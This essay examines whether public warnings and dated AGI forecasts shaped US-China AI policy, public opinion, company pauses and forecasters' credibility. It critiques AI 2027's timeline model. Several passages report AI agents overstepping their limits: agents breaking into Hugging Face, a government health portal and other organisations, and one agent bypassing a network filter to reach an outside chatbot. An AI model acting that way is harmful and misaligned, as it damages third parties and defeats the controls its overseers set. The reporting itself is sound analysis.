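Some evidence points the other way. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. *The three main doctrines* also cites a 1 trillion yuan investment announced by the Bank of China, and a Reuters report that Beijing had advised its AI leaders not to travel to the United States. These suggest that China regards AI as strategically important, though it could have done all of this without having AGI in mind.

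Outsiders can't see how Beijing makes these decisions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and revised rules, because China has no equivalent of open congressional hearings. A secret AGI project would leave little trace in those sources, at least until it needed enormous amounts of electricity.

There is also no good evidence that American talk of a race has changed Chinese policy. China set its 2030 goal in 2017 and Xi gave his instruction in 2018, years before *Situational Awareness*. To look for an effect, researchers could compare Chinese plans and speeches from before and after November 2024 to see whether interest in AGI grew. But even if it did, the cause might be a shortage of American chips or DeepSeek's success rather than anything an American commission wrote. A Chinese speech or internal document that cited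 the commission would be stronger evidence.

### How talk of a race could become true

Even if neither government is racing to superintelligence now, each could start because it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side prefers to race whatever the other does, a country in a trust dilemma races only if it thinks the other probably will. Both would rather hold back together than race alone, because superintelligence could provoke a war, escape control or give a few people at home too much power.

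Let R be the value to a country of mutual restraint, T the value of racing alone, P the value of a race between both, and S the value of being the only one to hold back. In a trust dilemma R is greater than T, and P is greater than S. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, a country does better to hold back too when

q > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

With invented values of 10 for R, 8 for T, 4 for P and 0 for S, the threshold is 4/6, or about 67%. Two governments that each put q at 75% would both hold back. If a year of speeches about winning the race lowered q to 60%, both would race, even though only their expectations of each other had changed.

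Talk alone could most plausibly speed up a race between states by making one state think that another will race. A proposal for a Manhattan Project should make Beijing think this about Washington, while a forecast that AGI is three years away needn't. Amodei's hope that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Katzke and Futerman quote, should have the same effect as the proposal. They point out that arguments like Amodei's give China and Russia good reason to worry about their security.

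The model assumes that governments believe winning is dangerous. An official who thinks superintelligence will be easy to control will prefer racing while the other side holds back (T) to mutual restraint (R), and will race whatever the other side does. Safety advocates who explain why it may be hard to control therefore make restraint more likely, at least among listeners who believe them. Aschenbrenner expected a winner to be fairly safe, so his argument favored racing.

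### Talks between the rivals

In 2026 the US and Chinese governments began to talk about the dangers of AI, which would be surprising if warnings mainly caused governments to race. There was a small precedent in 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people must stay in control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed. In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they would set up a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

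American and Chinese teams discussed AI again in September, during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. When Xi visited Washington a few days later, he and Trump agreed to set up a safety channel, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Trump wanted to call the technology "super intelligence" and said Xi seemed to like the name. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

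In November Bessent said the governments would warn each other promptly about serious incidents, and that he also expected them to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure it always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that this agreement was not in any written statement.

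None of this slows the development of AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China threatened countermeasures, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described Xi's warmth toward Trump as an attempt to stop the chip fight from getting worse. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the détente. Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" that would stifle superintelligence.

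Even the incident channel needs work. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as US-China relations allow, partly because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up.

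In the trust dilemma, a channel like this could raise q a little. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call could keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the channel would not reveal whether either side was secretly building superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think restraint depends on verification, which neither government has agreed to.

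The safety advocates' subject is now on the agenda of presidents, but their warnings may not have caused the dialogue. The talks came after the warnings but also after other events that could explain them, and the same objection applies to blaming *Situational Awareness* for Stargate. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for fear that hackers would exploit it, and reports on the May meeting mentioned this as part of the background. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months before the September summit, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. When Triolo was asked what might trigger a call on the new channel, he gave the example of an AI agent getting into websites without permission.

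These incidents probably mattered more than any forecast. They match what the two governments agreed to discuss, and *AI 2027*, which the American vice president had reportedly read, had been out for a year before the first agreement. The briefing papers from May and September would show whether the officials were also thinking about how soon AGI might arrive.

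## Does public warning lead to caution?

Advocates of open warnings hoped that the public would hear that AGI might be near and dangerous, that they would come to favour caution, and that governments or companies would then act. Any of these steps can fail. A warning can also lead to action without changing public opinion, because a prime minister may act on something most voters have never heard.

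### Who was listening

By 2023 the typical American already expected AGI sooner than most AI safety researchers did. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports results from nationally representative surveys run that year by the nonprofit Sentience Institute. The median guess was two years for AI with "general intelligence" and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Many people probably weren't distinguishing carefully between these terms. Still, the claim that AGI could be near may not have been new to them.

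Few people seem to have looked into the danger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 pause letter, the one-sentence extinction statement and the British safety summit that November. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI. Someone can read a front-page story without searching for more, so the warnings may have reached more people than the search data suggests.

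The warnings had not convinced everyone who works on the technology. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, though 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and those who care about safety may have been more likely to respond.

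### Whether a nearer date makes people more cautious

One experiment has tested whether the date in a warning affects how people respond, though the warning was about jobs. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected transformative AI to threaten a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, with a different year given to each group: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group read no date. Participants then said how worried they were about losing their jobs and whether they supported a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

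Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried or more supportive of any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, they found more concern about unemployment from technology than in the control group, but no change in policy views. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. The researchers suggested that people may have found it more credible than a claim that AI would take their jobs almost immediately.

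The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. At the usual 5% significance level, a comparison of two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × √(2/610) ≈ 0.16

standard deviations. A smaller difference would often go unnoticed, but a near date plainly did not transform anyone's politics.

Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, a year before *AI 2027*, and their participants read a short passage once. A long, vivid story might have a larger effect. Nobody seems to have run the same test with warnings about extinction, which may affect people differently from warnings about jobs. Until someone does, advocates have little reason to think that moving a predicted date from 2030 to 2027 will make the public demand more from its government. The survey gives some support to the leader of PauseAI US,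 who thought her movement spent too long on timelines.

Other research suggests that the subject of a warning matters more than its date. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children were the most effective at moving people to act, and those about existential risk were the least effective in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues gave three reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They thought *AI 2027* had the second problem, because readers with no feel for exponential growth would find its timetable unrealistic.

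The explanation about death is the weakest, because it comes from terror management theory, and a large replication project, Many Labs 4, failed to reproduce one of that theory's classic effects. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and advocacy organisations, so they are not neutral about messaging, though their finding is unwelcome to people who, like them, worry about extinction.

Some audiences become more worried after hearing the strongest version of the warning. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people surveyed before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI, developed without restraint, would cause an existential catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. But an audience with a median estimate of 50% before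 the event is hardly typical, and the study seems to have had no control group and no later check on whether the change lasted.

### Worry about AI

Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned, more excited, or equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. WOWO's *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds* gives a recent figure of 52%, the same as in August 2023.

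Nearly all of the increase therefore came in the first eight months of 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement were published in those months, but millions of people also first used ChatGPT then, and the poll can't show which mattered more. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, which presented the nearest dates to the largest audiences, had no visible effect on this measure.

Concern about the speed of development may have grown a little since 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, another report on the Sentience Institute's work, says that 49% of Americans thought in 2023 that AI was developing too fast. In October 2026 a poll by the Associated Press and NORC put the share at 64%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). That looks like a rise of 15 points. But 19% of the people in the 2023 survey said they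 were uncertain, and hardly anyone in the 2026 poll fell outside its three answers of too fast, about right and too slow. Without the uncertain people, the 2023 share is

49 / (100 − 19) ≈ 60%

so the real increase could be as little as 4 points.

Whatever the trend, most Americans favour caution when polled. In the 2023 surveys, 63% supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, more than half said slowing AI development would be good, and nearly three in four said technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China.

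Much of this caution has nothing to do with AGI. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), published by Gallup in May 2026, reported that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre near them, and that 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that the share of workers who worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27%. One truck driver told reporters for the AP-NORC poll that he pictured self-driving lorries on the interstate day and night. He also brought up the film *Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control where AI went.

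### The 4% forecast

Survey respondents can say they worry about an issue without ranking it above others, since they can call ten issues very important in the same survey. Gallup's best-known question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", requires them to choose, and they answer in their own words (Gallup, 2026).

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Alexander stood by a forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI in that poll in 2027, even after AI had become capable of advanced hacking. They expected the most frightening capabilities to stay secret. They also thought the poll's results were hard to change, because only 1% had named climate change the month before, and doubted that AI hackers would cause more than four times as much concern.

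Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table has no separate category for AI. The nearest one, the advancement of computers and technology, stood at 1% in August and September 2026, the same as climate and the environment. In a typical sample of about 1,000 people, that means about ten named technology, and about 40 would have to for the forecast to be correct. Gallup may count some AI worries elsewhere, such as under unemployment if a person says AI is taking jobs.

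The forecast can't be settled until 2027, but its reasoning has held up well so far. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The forecasters had assumed the hacking would stay secret, but newspapers covered it widely, and two months later technology was still the main worry of only one person in a hundred.

Other polls from the midterm campaign found similar results. In late October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. In April, 93% of senior congressional staffers surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected inflation to be among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 6% chose AI or data centres.

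Legislators are unlikely to lose their seats for ignoring an issue that voters worry about but don't prioritise. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that interest groups and officials mostly decide what happens on such issues. Voters who do care about AI also lack an obvious party to support. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach, economy is front and center* (2026) reports that 51% of adults surveyed in July said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party would do better.

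Low priority still leaves officials free to act on a warning if they believe it, as the British government did in 2023.

### Britain in 2023

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei on 24 May 2023, two months after the pause letter. Six days later all three signed the statement on extinction. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

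At the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Leading companies agreed that governments could test their new models, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute with the staff and budget to test them.

This is the best case for the view that a warning can lead officials to act. They acted quickly and addressed the danger that the warnings described, and no break-in by an AI system had prompted them. Their action also didn't depend on a predicted date, since the extinction statement contained none.

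It is harder to tell whose warning influenced the British government. Sunak heard from company leaders in person. He also wanted Britain to be the home of global AI regulation, which gave him a reason to hold a summit whether or not he feared extinction. Safety advocates had spent years laying the groundwork, but the government could still have listened to Altman if it had ignored all of them.

The summit did not lead to binding rules. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and its September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill on the most capable models. A parliamentary committee was still asking for a comprehensive AI law that month. The warnings of 2023 led Britain to set up a capable team of testers, but did not result in the government having the power to make a company stop.

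### Washington in 2025

US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027* soon after it came out, as he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Two months later the White House published its plan for winning the AI race.

A sitting vice president read the warning within weeks, about as much as any forecaster could hope for, but policy did not become more cautious. His reason was that a rival might have powerful AI too. Campos had predicted in 2022 that officials who thought about the technology would also think about this.

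*AI 2027* seems to have done little to push Vance toward either racing or caution. The administration had set its course before the scenario was published. Trump ordered the AI Action Plan in January 2025, within days of taking office, to keep America dominant in AI. In February, Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. In July 2026, Axios described the administration as having only just come around to the idea of AI safety.

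The authors also spoke at OpenAI, Harvard and the Federation of American Scientists, and congressional staff played their war game. No public record shows that any of these listeners wrote a law or an order as a result. Such influence is often invisible, though, because staffers rarely cite conversations.

### Laws, an accord and pauses

California's governor signed SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. These duties resemble two of the four measures that Kokotajlo and Dean Ball proposed in 2024. That December, New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

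Advocates can claim more credit for these laws than for anything else governments or companies did. Both were written before the break-ins of 2026, and Encode, a campaign group concerned with AI risks, co-sponsored California's. But neither law slows AI development, and California's passed only after legislators dropped the testing and liability rules that companies disliked most.

Much more happened in the summer and autumn of 2026, and the timing suggests a different cause.

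| Action | Date | Warning shortly before | Incident shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain announces a safety summit | 7 June 2023 | Extinction statement, 8 days | None comparable |
| White House plan to speed up AI | 23 July 2025 | *AI 2027*, 16 weeks | None comparable |
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | *AI 2027*, 6 months | None involving loss of control |
| OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 18 August 2026 | Letter from lab employees, July | Attack on Hugging Face, 5 weeks |
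| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | By 25 September 2026 | Amodei's call to slow down, 13 days | Agent evades network controls, 5 days |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Amodei's call to slow down, 17 days | Same incident, 9 days |

The companies tied their pauses to particular failures. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. It then halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's August pause covered training by trial and reward for models it was preparing to release. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, one of its agents bypassed a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable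 models. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

A company has reason to switch off software that is attacking strangers even if it doesn't believe AGI is near, because it has lawyers, customers and regulators to think about. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, in March 2019, though no movement had spent years warning of the aircraft's dangers.

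Warnings without an incident had failed for more than three years to make the same companies stop development. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter did not happen. In February 2026, before any of the break-ins, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported at the time.

The White House accord is a weaker response than the pauses. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but these promises are voluntary and legally unenforceable. Three days earlier Trump had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord's origins are also less clear than those of the pauses, because it followed both Amodei's essay and a summer of incidents.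 Even the essay, the most effective warning of the year, owed part of its force to an incident, since Amodei gave the swarm of OpenAI agents as one of his two reasons.

Advocates can still argue that their work affected how people responded to the incidents. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, grew out of the AI safety field. The labs already had written policies on dangerous capabilities, and officials already had terms for systems that escape control. This may have made the response faster or better, but nobody can check, because there is no comparable case of AI agents breaking into real organisations without earlier warnings.

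Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women used a dial to record their reactions to messages about AI risk as they heard them. The case for safety rules that worked with all four groups began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to the Hugging Face attack, and then turned to future catastrophe. Participants accepted the warning about the future after hearing about an attack that had already happened, an example advocates did not have in 2023. But focus groups are small, and people who approve of a message may never call a legislator.

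## What missed dates do to credibility

Someone who warns that AGI will arrive by a certain year has to wait for the evidence, unlike someone who gives a warning after a real attack. If the year passes without AGI, people may stop listening to whoever predicted it.

In 2023 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that efforts to warn people about AI had succeeded too soon. Prominent scientists and company heads had just endorsed the warning about extinction, and politicians were risking their reputations on it. The writer thought that AI that could threaten human survival was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30. In that case, by 2028 AI would have produced useful products and the harms that AI ethicists had been describing, but no catastrophe. The politicians would look silly, and people would remember the warning as a false alarm, as many remember *The Limits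 to Growth*, the 1972 book about a planet running out of resources. Leaders would then be hardest to persuade just as the real danger began.

The writer advised advocates to say openly that nobody knew when AGI would arrive and that it could easily be more than ten years away. The writer didn't conclude that everyone should have kept quiet, since preparing might take decades. The writer also advised advocates to ally with the ethicists, who by 2028 might seem to have been right.

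One reader replied that even if dangerous AI was 30 years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would accuse the advocates of 2023 of crying wolf. The writer accepted this as a strong counterargument. Another participant thought impressive progress could make matters worse, because if AI was useful and seemed harmless, people would say the doomers had delayed something wonderful.

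So far events have supported the first reader's view. By the autumn of 2026 AI had advanced quickly and broken into strangers' computers, and Americans were as concerned about it as they had been in August 2023. But the best-known appeals of 2023 named no year, so nobody could say their date had passed. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both pointed to 2027, so it is too early to judge them.

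### How far a missed date should lower trust

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 2%. A listener thinks each is equally likely to be the better guide. If AGI doesn't arrive, the first forecaster had given that outcome 80% and the second 98%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.82. The listener's trust in the first should fall from 50% to

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98) ≈ 45%

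That is a small loss, because the first forecaster had said all along that AGI probably wouldn't come by then. If AGI had arrived, the listener's trust in the first forecaster should have risen to 91%.

A missed date damages a more confident forecaster's credibility much more. Trust in someone who had given AGI a 90% chance would fall from 50% to about 9%. Repeated misses also add up. Five failed 20% forecasts would lower trust to about 27% if they were independent. They seldom are, since a forecaster who expects AGI in 2027 and then in 2028 is usually making the same mistake twice, so the second miss reveals less than the first.

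### Why reputations may suffer more

The calculation assumes the listener remembers the 20%. Someone who remembers only "AGI in 2027" has in effect heard 100%, and the same formula reduces their trust to zero.

In an online discussion of how to talk about reasons why AGI might *not* be near, participants disagreed about whether advocates should speak as if it was. One said they should, unless they had extremely strong evidence that it wasn't. This participant argued that the public can take in only one idea at a time and will drop the "probably" from "AGI is probably near", and that relaxing too early is more dangerous than relaxing too late. Another answered that some listeners can tell a substantial probability from a certainty, that they are the most important people to convince, and that they will notice overconfidence. The second participant has the better case, because an advocate who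 describes a 20% chance of AGI as "near" can no longer say, if it doesn't arrive, that this was always the more likely outcome.

The person who started the discussion doubted that AGI was near but hesitated to explain why, in case a list of what AI still lacks guided developers. But hesitating also did harm, because people who thought AGI was imminent were suffering, neglecting their savings and dropping research that would take years to produce results. One reply was that this caution is mostly unnecessary, because researchers usually know what is holding them back but can't fix it. If many sceptics do hold back, the old rule against publishing technical reasons suppresses arguments for later dates as well, and public forecasts will be earlier than what people in the field believe.

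In 2025, a LessWrong post proposed that the community should reconsider its fears if nothing terrible had happened by 2028. One reader objected that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so a quiet 2028 would prove little. The person who wrote the post had not known this. Another participant said the confusion was natural, because *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* had reached ordinary people and forecasts of later dates had not.

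The post's writer also doubted that most people can treat a 10% chance of disaster as anything but impossible or certain. The writer expected that by 2028 the public would either have forgotten *AI 2027* or be using its failure to dismiss other forecasts, and asked what anyone could observe by then that would count against their fears. One reader, who had been thinking about superintelligence since the early 2000s, answered "Very little". Another suggested checking in 2032 or 2034, when growth in computing power would probably have slowed. These answers may be honest, but outsiders will find it hard to trust a belief that nothing can weaken for seven years.

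Newspapers soon treated a forecast as a date. At the end of 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague published a new forecasting model, and the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared the old modal year with the new model's median, which made the delay look longer than it was. It also admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

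### False alarms about the weather

Weather services issue enough warnings for researchers to test whether false alarms reduce trust. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. The evidence from hurricanes is more hopeful. In the summer of 1996 officials told people on the coast of the Carolinas to leave before Hurricane Bertha, and again less than two months later before Hurricane Fran. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents and found that the earlier false alarm had little effect on whether they left the second time.

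Neither case is much like forecasting AGI. A tornado warning lasts less than an hour, and people in some counties hear several a year. A forecast of AGI covers years, and nobody has yet seen one come true. The hurricane result suggests that people forgive a mistaken warning if they can see why the forecaster was worried, such as a storm on the map. AI forecasters can point to models that keep improving, which may have the same effect.

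Nobody seems to have measured whether a missed AI date lowers trust. Researchers could survey readers of *AI 2027* before the end of 2027 and again afterwards, and compare their answers with those of similar people who haven't read it.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*'s model

A forecaster can lose credibility before the predicted date arrives if the reasoning doesn't hold up. *AI 2027* came with five research supplements and simulation code, which made it look more rigorous than other scenarios. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal (2025), examined the supplement that forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's job at 30 times the speed and one-thirtieth of the cost of a person.

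The simpler of the team's two methods used METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. In early 2025 the best model could manage, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. The team assumed that this time would double in 4.5 months. They gave about a 40% chance to a curve on which every later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, an endless series of doublings takes only

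4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so AI can do tasks of infinite length before the end of 2029, whatever it could do at the start. A Reddit user set the starting ability to 15 billionths of a second, and the likeliest arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The choice of curve can halve the forecast time. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would have to complete tasks that take people about ten years, roughly 16 doublings up from 15 minutes. Those doublings take six years if each lasts 4.5 months, but about three if the first lasts 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before.

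The team's reasons for the faster curve were weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. But the shorter delay makes progress look faster on a chart of release dates than it really was, so it is a reason to expect a slower trend. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted them. Depending on the curve, the superhuman coder would arrive anywhere from within a year to never.

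A graph the team had been sharing caused more embarrassment. Alexander had called it *AI 2027*'s prediction, and Kokotajlo had pointed out that a newly tested AI model fell on its line. But the line didn't come from the team's forecasting model. Lifland had meant it to give "a rough sense" of the forecast, and when he checked it against real simulations, he agreed that it was unrepresentative.

Some weeks earlier, when the Reddit user raised the problem of starting points, Kokotajlo and Alexander had conceded that they built the accelerating curve in a "quick-and-dirty way", but they still thought it a real possibility that fitted recent trends. Replying to titotal's critique for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland apologised for the graph, dropped the argument about release dates and awarded a $500 bounty for the corrections. He defended using judgement where data was missing, and maintained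 that the model was the "least bad" available. Depending on the method, his revised version gave a median date of 2029 or 2030 for the superhuman coder, and a chance of about 25% to 40% that it would come by the end of 2027. Ruling out the accelerating curve but accepting the rest of the model still gave a chance of more than 10%.

One reader objected that the publicity had blurred two kinds of evidence. The intuitions of people with a good record are worth something, this reader wrote, but they differ from a trend that anyone can extend. Another reader saw the calculations as a check that the story did not contradict known trends, and thought nobody should have taken them for its source. Lifland considered adding a prominent disclaimer but hesitated because it might make people outside the rationalist community dismiss the forecast as useless. He admitted that this could be motivated reasoning.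 A disclaimer would have put off some readers in 2025, but it would also have given the team something to point to in 2028 if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

Others thought the criticism went too far. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* called it valuable but said that in places it demanded too close a match with past data, and that its title didn't need the word "bad". Someone who had already set the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero in the team's code praised the critique in *The practical value of flawed models*, but argued that flawed models can still be useful in practice.

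The critique shows that the model can't support much confidence in any particular year, but it doesn't show that 2027 was wrong. Its writer offered no alternative date, and advised choosing plans that work whether AGI comes early or late. The writer also advised against basing life decisions on a "shoddy toy model", as some readers of *AI 2027* apparently had.

### How the forecasts moved

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's for a superhuman coder was 2030. Ten months later, in February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Full coding automation should come before AGI, so Kokotajlo's AGI date had slipped by at least a year, and by his estimate AGI was no closer than when *AI 2027* came out.

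That month the two men graded their own predictions in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of their descriptions of the AI industry were on schedule. The scenario began in April 2025 and went from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly months 21 to 33. At 65% of that pace, this would take place in months 32 to 51, from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

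The individual results were uneven. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than forecast. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, was a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%. The shortfall was partly due to flaws in the test. OpenAI later audited 138 of its 500 problems and found that at least 59% of those, or about 82 problems, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the test, so a model that solved everything correctly might still have scored below 85%.

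AI Futures Project's clearest mistake was overestimating how much AI speeds up AI research. In METR's controlled trial, open-source developers took longer when they could use AI coding tools from early 2025. AI Futures Project explained that this study had not come out when they wrote the scenario, so their starting estimate was too high, and the speedup had only reached that estimate by the end of 2025. The faulty graph also hurt them, because METR's 80% time horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the line they had shown the public, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical *AI 2027* run of their real model.

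AI Futures Project marked its own predictions, which warrants some suspicion, but it chose the less flattering average. Counting each of the 15 predictions separately would have given a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The group thought this would give too much weight to computing power, the subject of seven predictions. The verbal predictions are easier to mark generously. One reader pointed out that the group had estimated the leading company's advantage at up to two months without naming the company.

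A wider group made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses AI Digest's survey of those forecasts. Respondents, who followed the field closely, expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

In 2026 the evidence began to move the other way. In April, Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, about the rate their original model had started from. In August they regraded the scenario and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of its pace (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By the earlier arithmetic, that pace would put the start of the leap to superintelligence between the spring and autumn of 2027, without allowing for slower growth in computing power.

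The scenario's forecasts for 2026 have had mixed results so far. It put the leading company's annualised revenue at $55 billion, which Anthropic had passed by the end of July, according to a source quoted by Reuters. It put that company's valuation at $2.5 trillion, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking to raise money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A central run of the original model implied that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks that take people about three working weeks, with 80% reliability. Nobody can check this properly, because METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, even at 50% reliability.

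### Scoring *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner's essays are harder to score because he called AGI by 2027 plausible without giving a probability. If 2027 ends without AGI, he can say he only called it plausible, but readers who remember the date may still trust him less.

In March 2026 a forum user had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, check the series against recent evidence. Claude listed revenue as the clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had expected a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure was $60 billion. A reader objected that Anthropic's figure was really about $20 billion, which shows why an AI's assessment should be checked. Despite the disputed figure, Claude's conclusion held up, since Anthropic's revenue was reportedly a little over $65 billion by the end of July, about a third short of the prediction. At the industry's rate of growth, the prediction may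 come true within a year.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an assessment by a person, identified a different failure. It rated three of the main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also listed in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which most forecasters don't do. The three on track were the growth in AI's capabilities, the pace of scaling and the spending on data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026.

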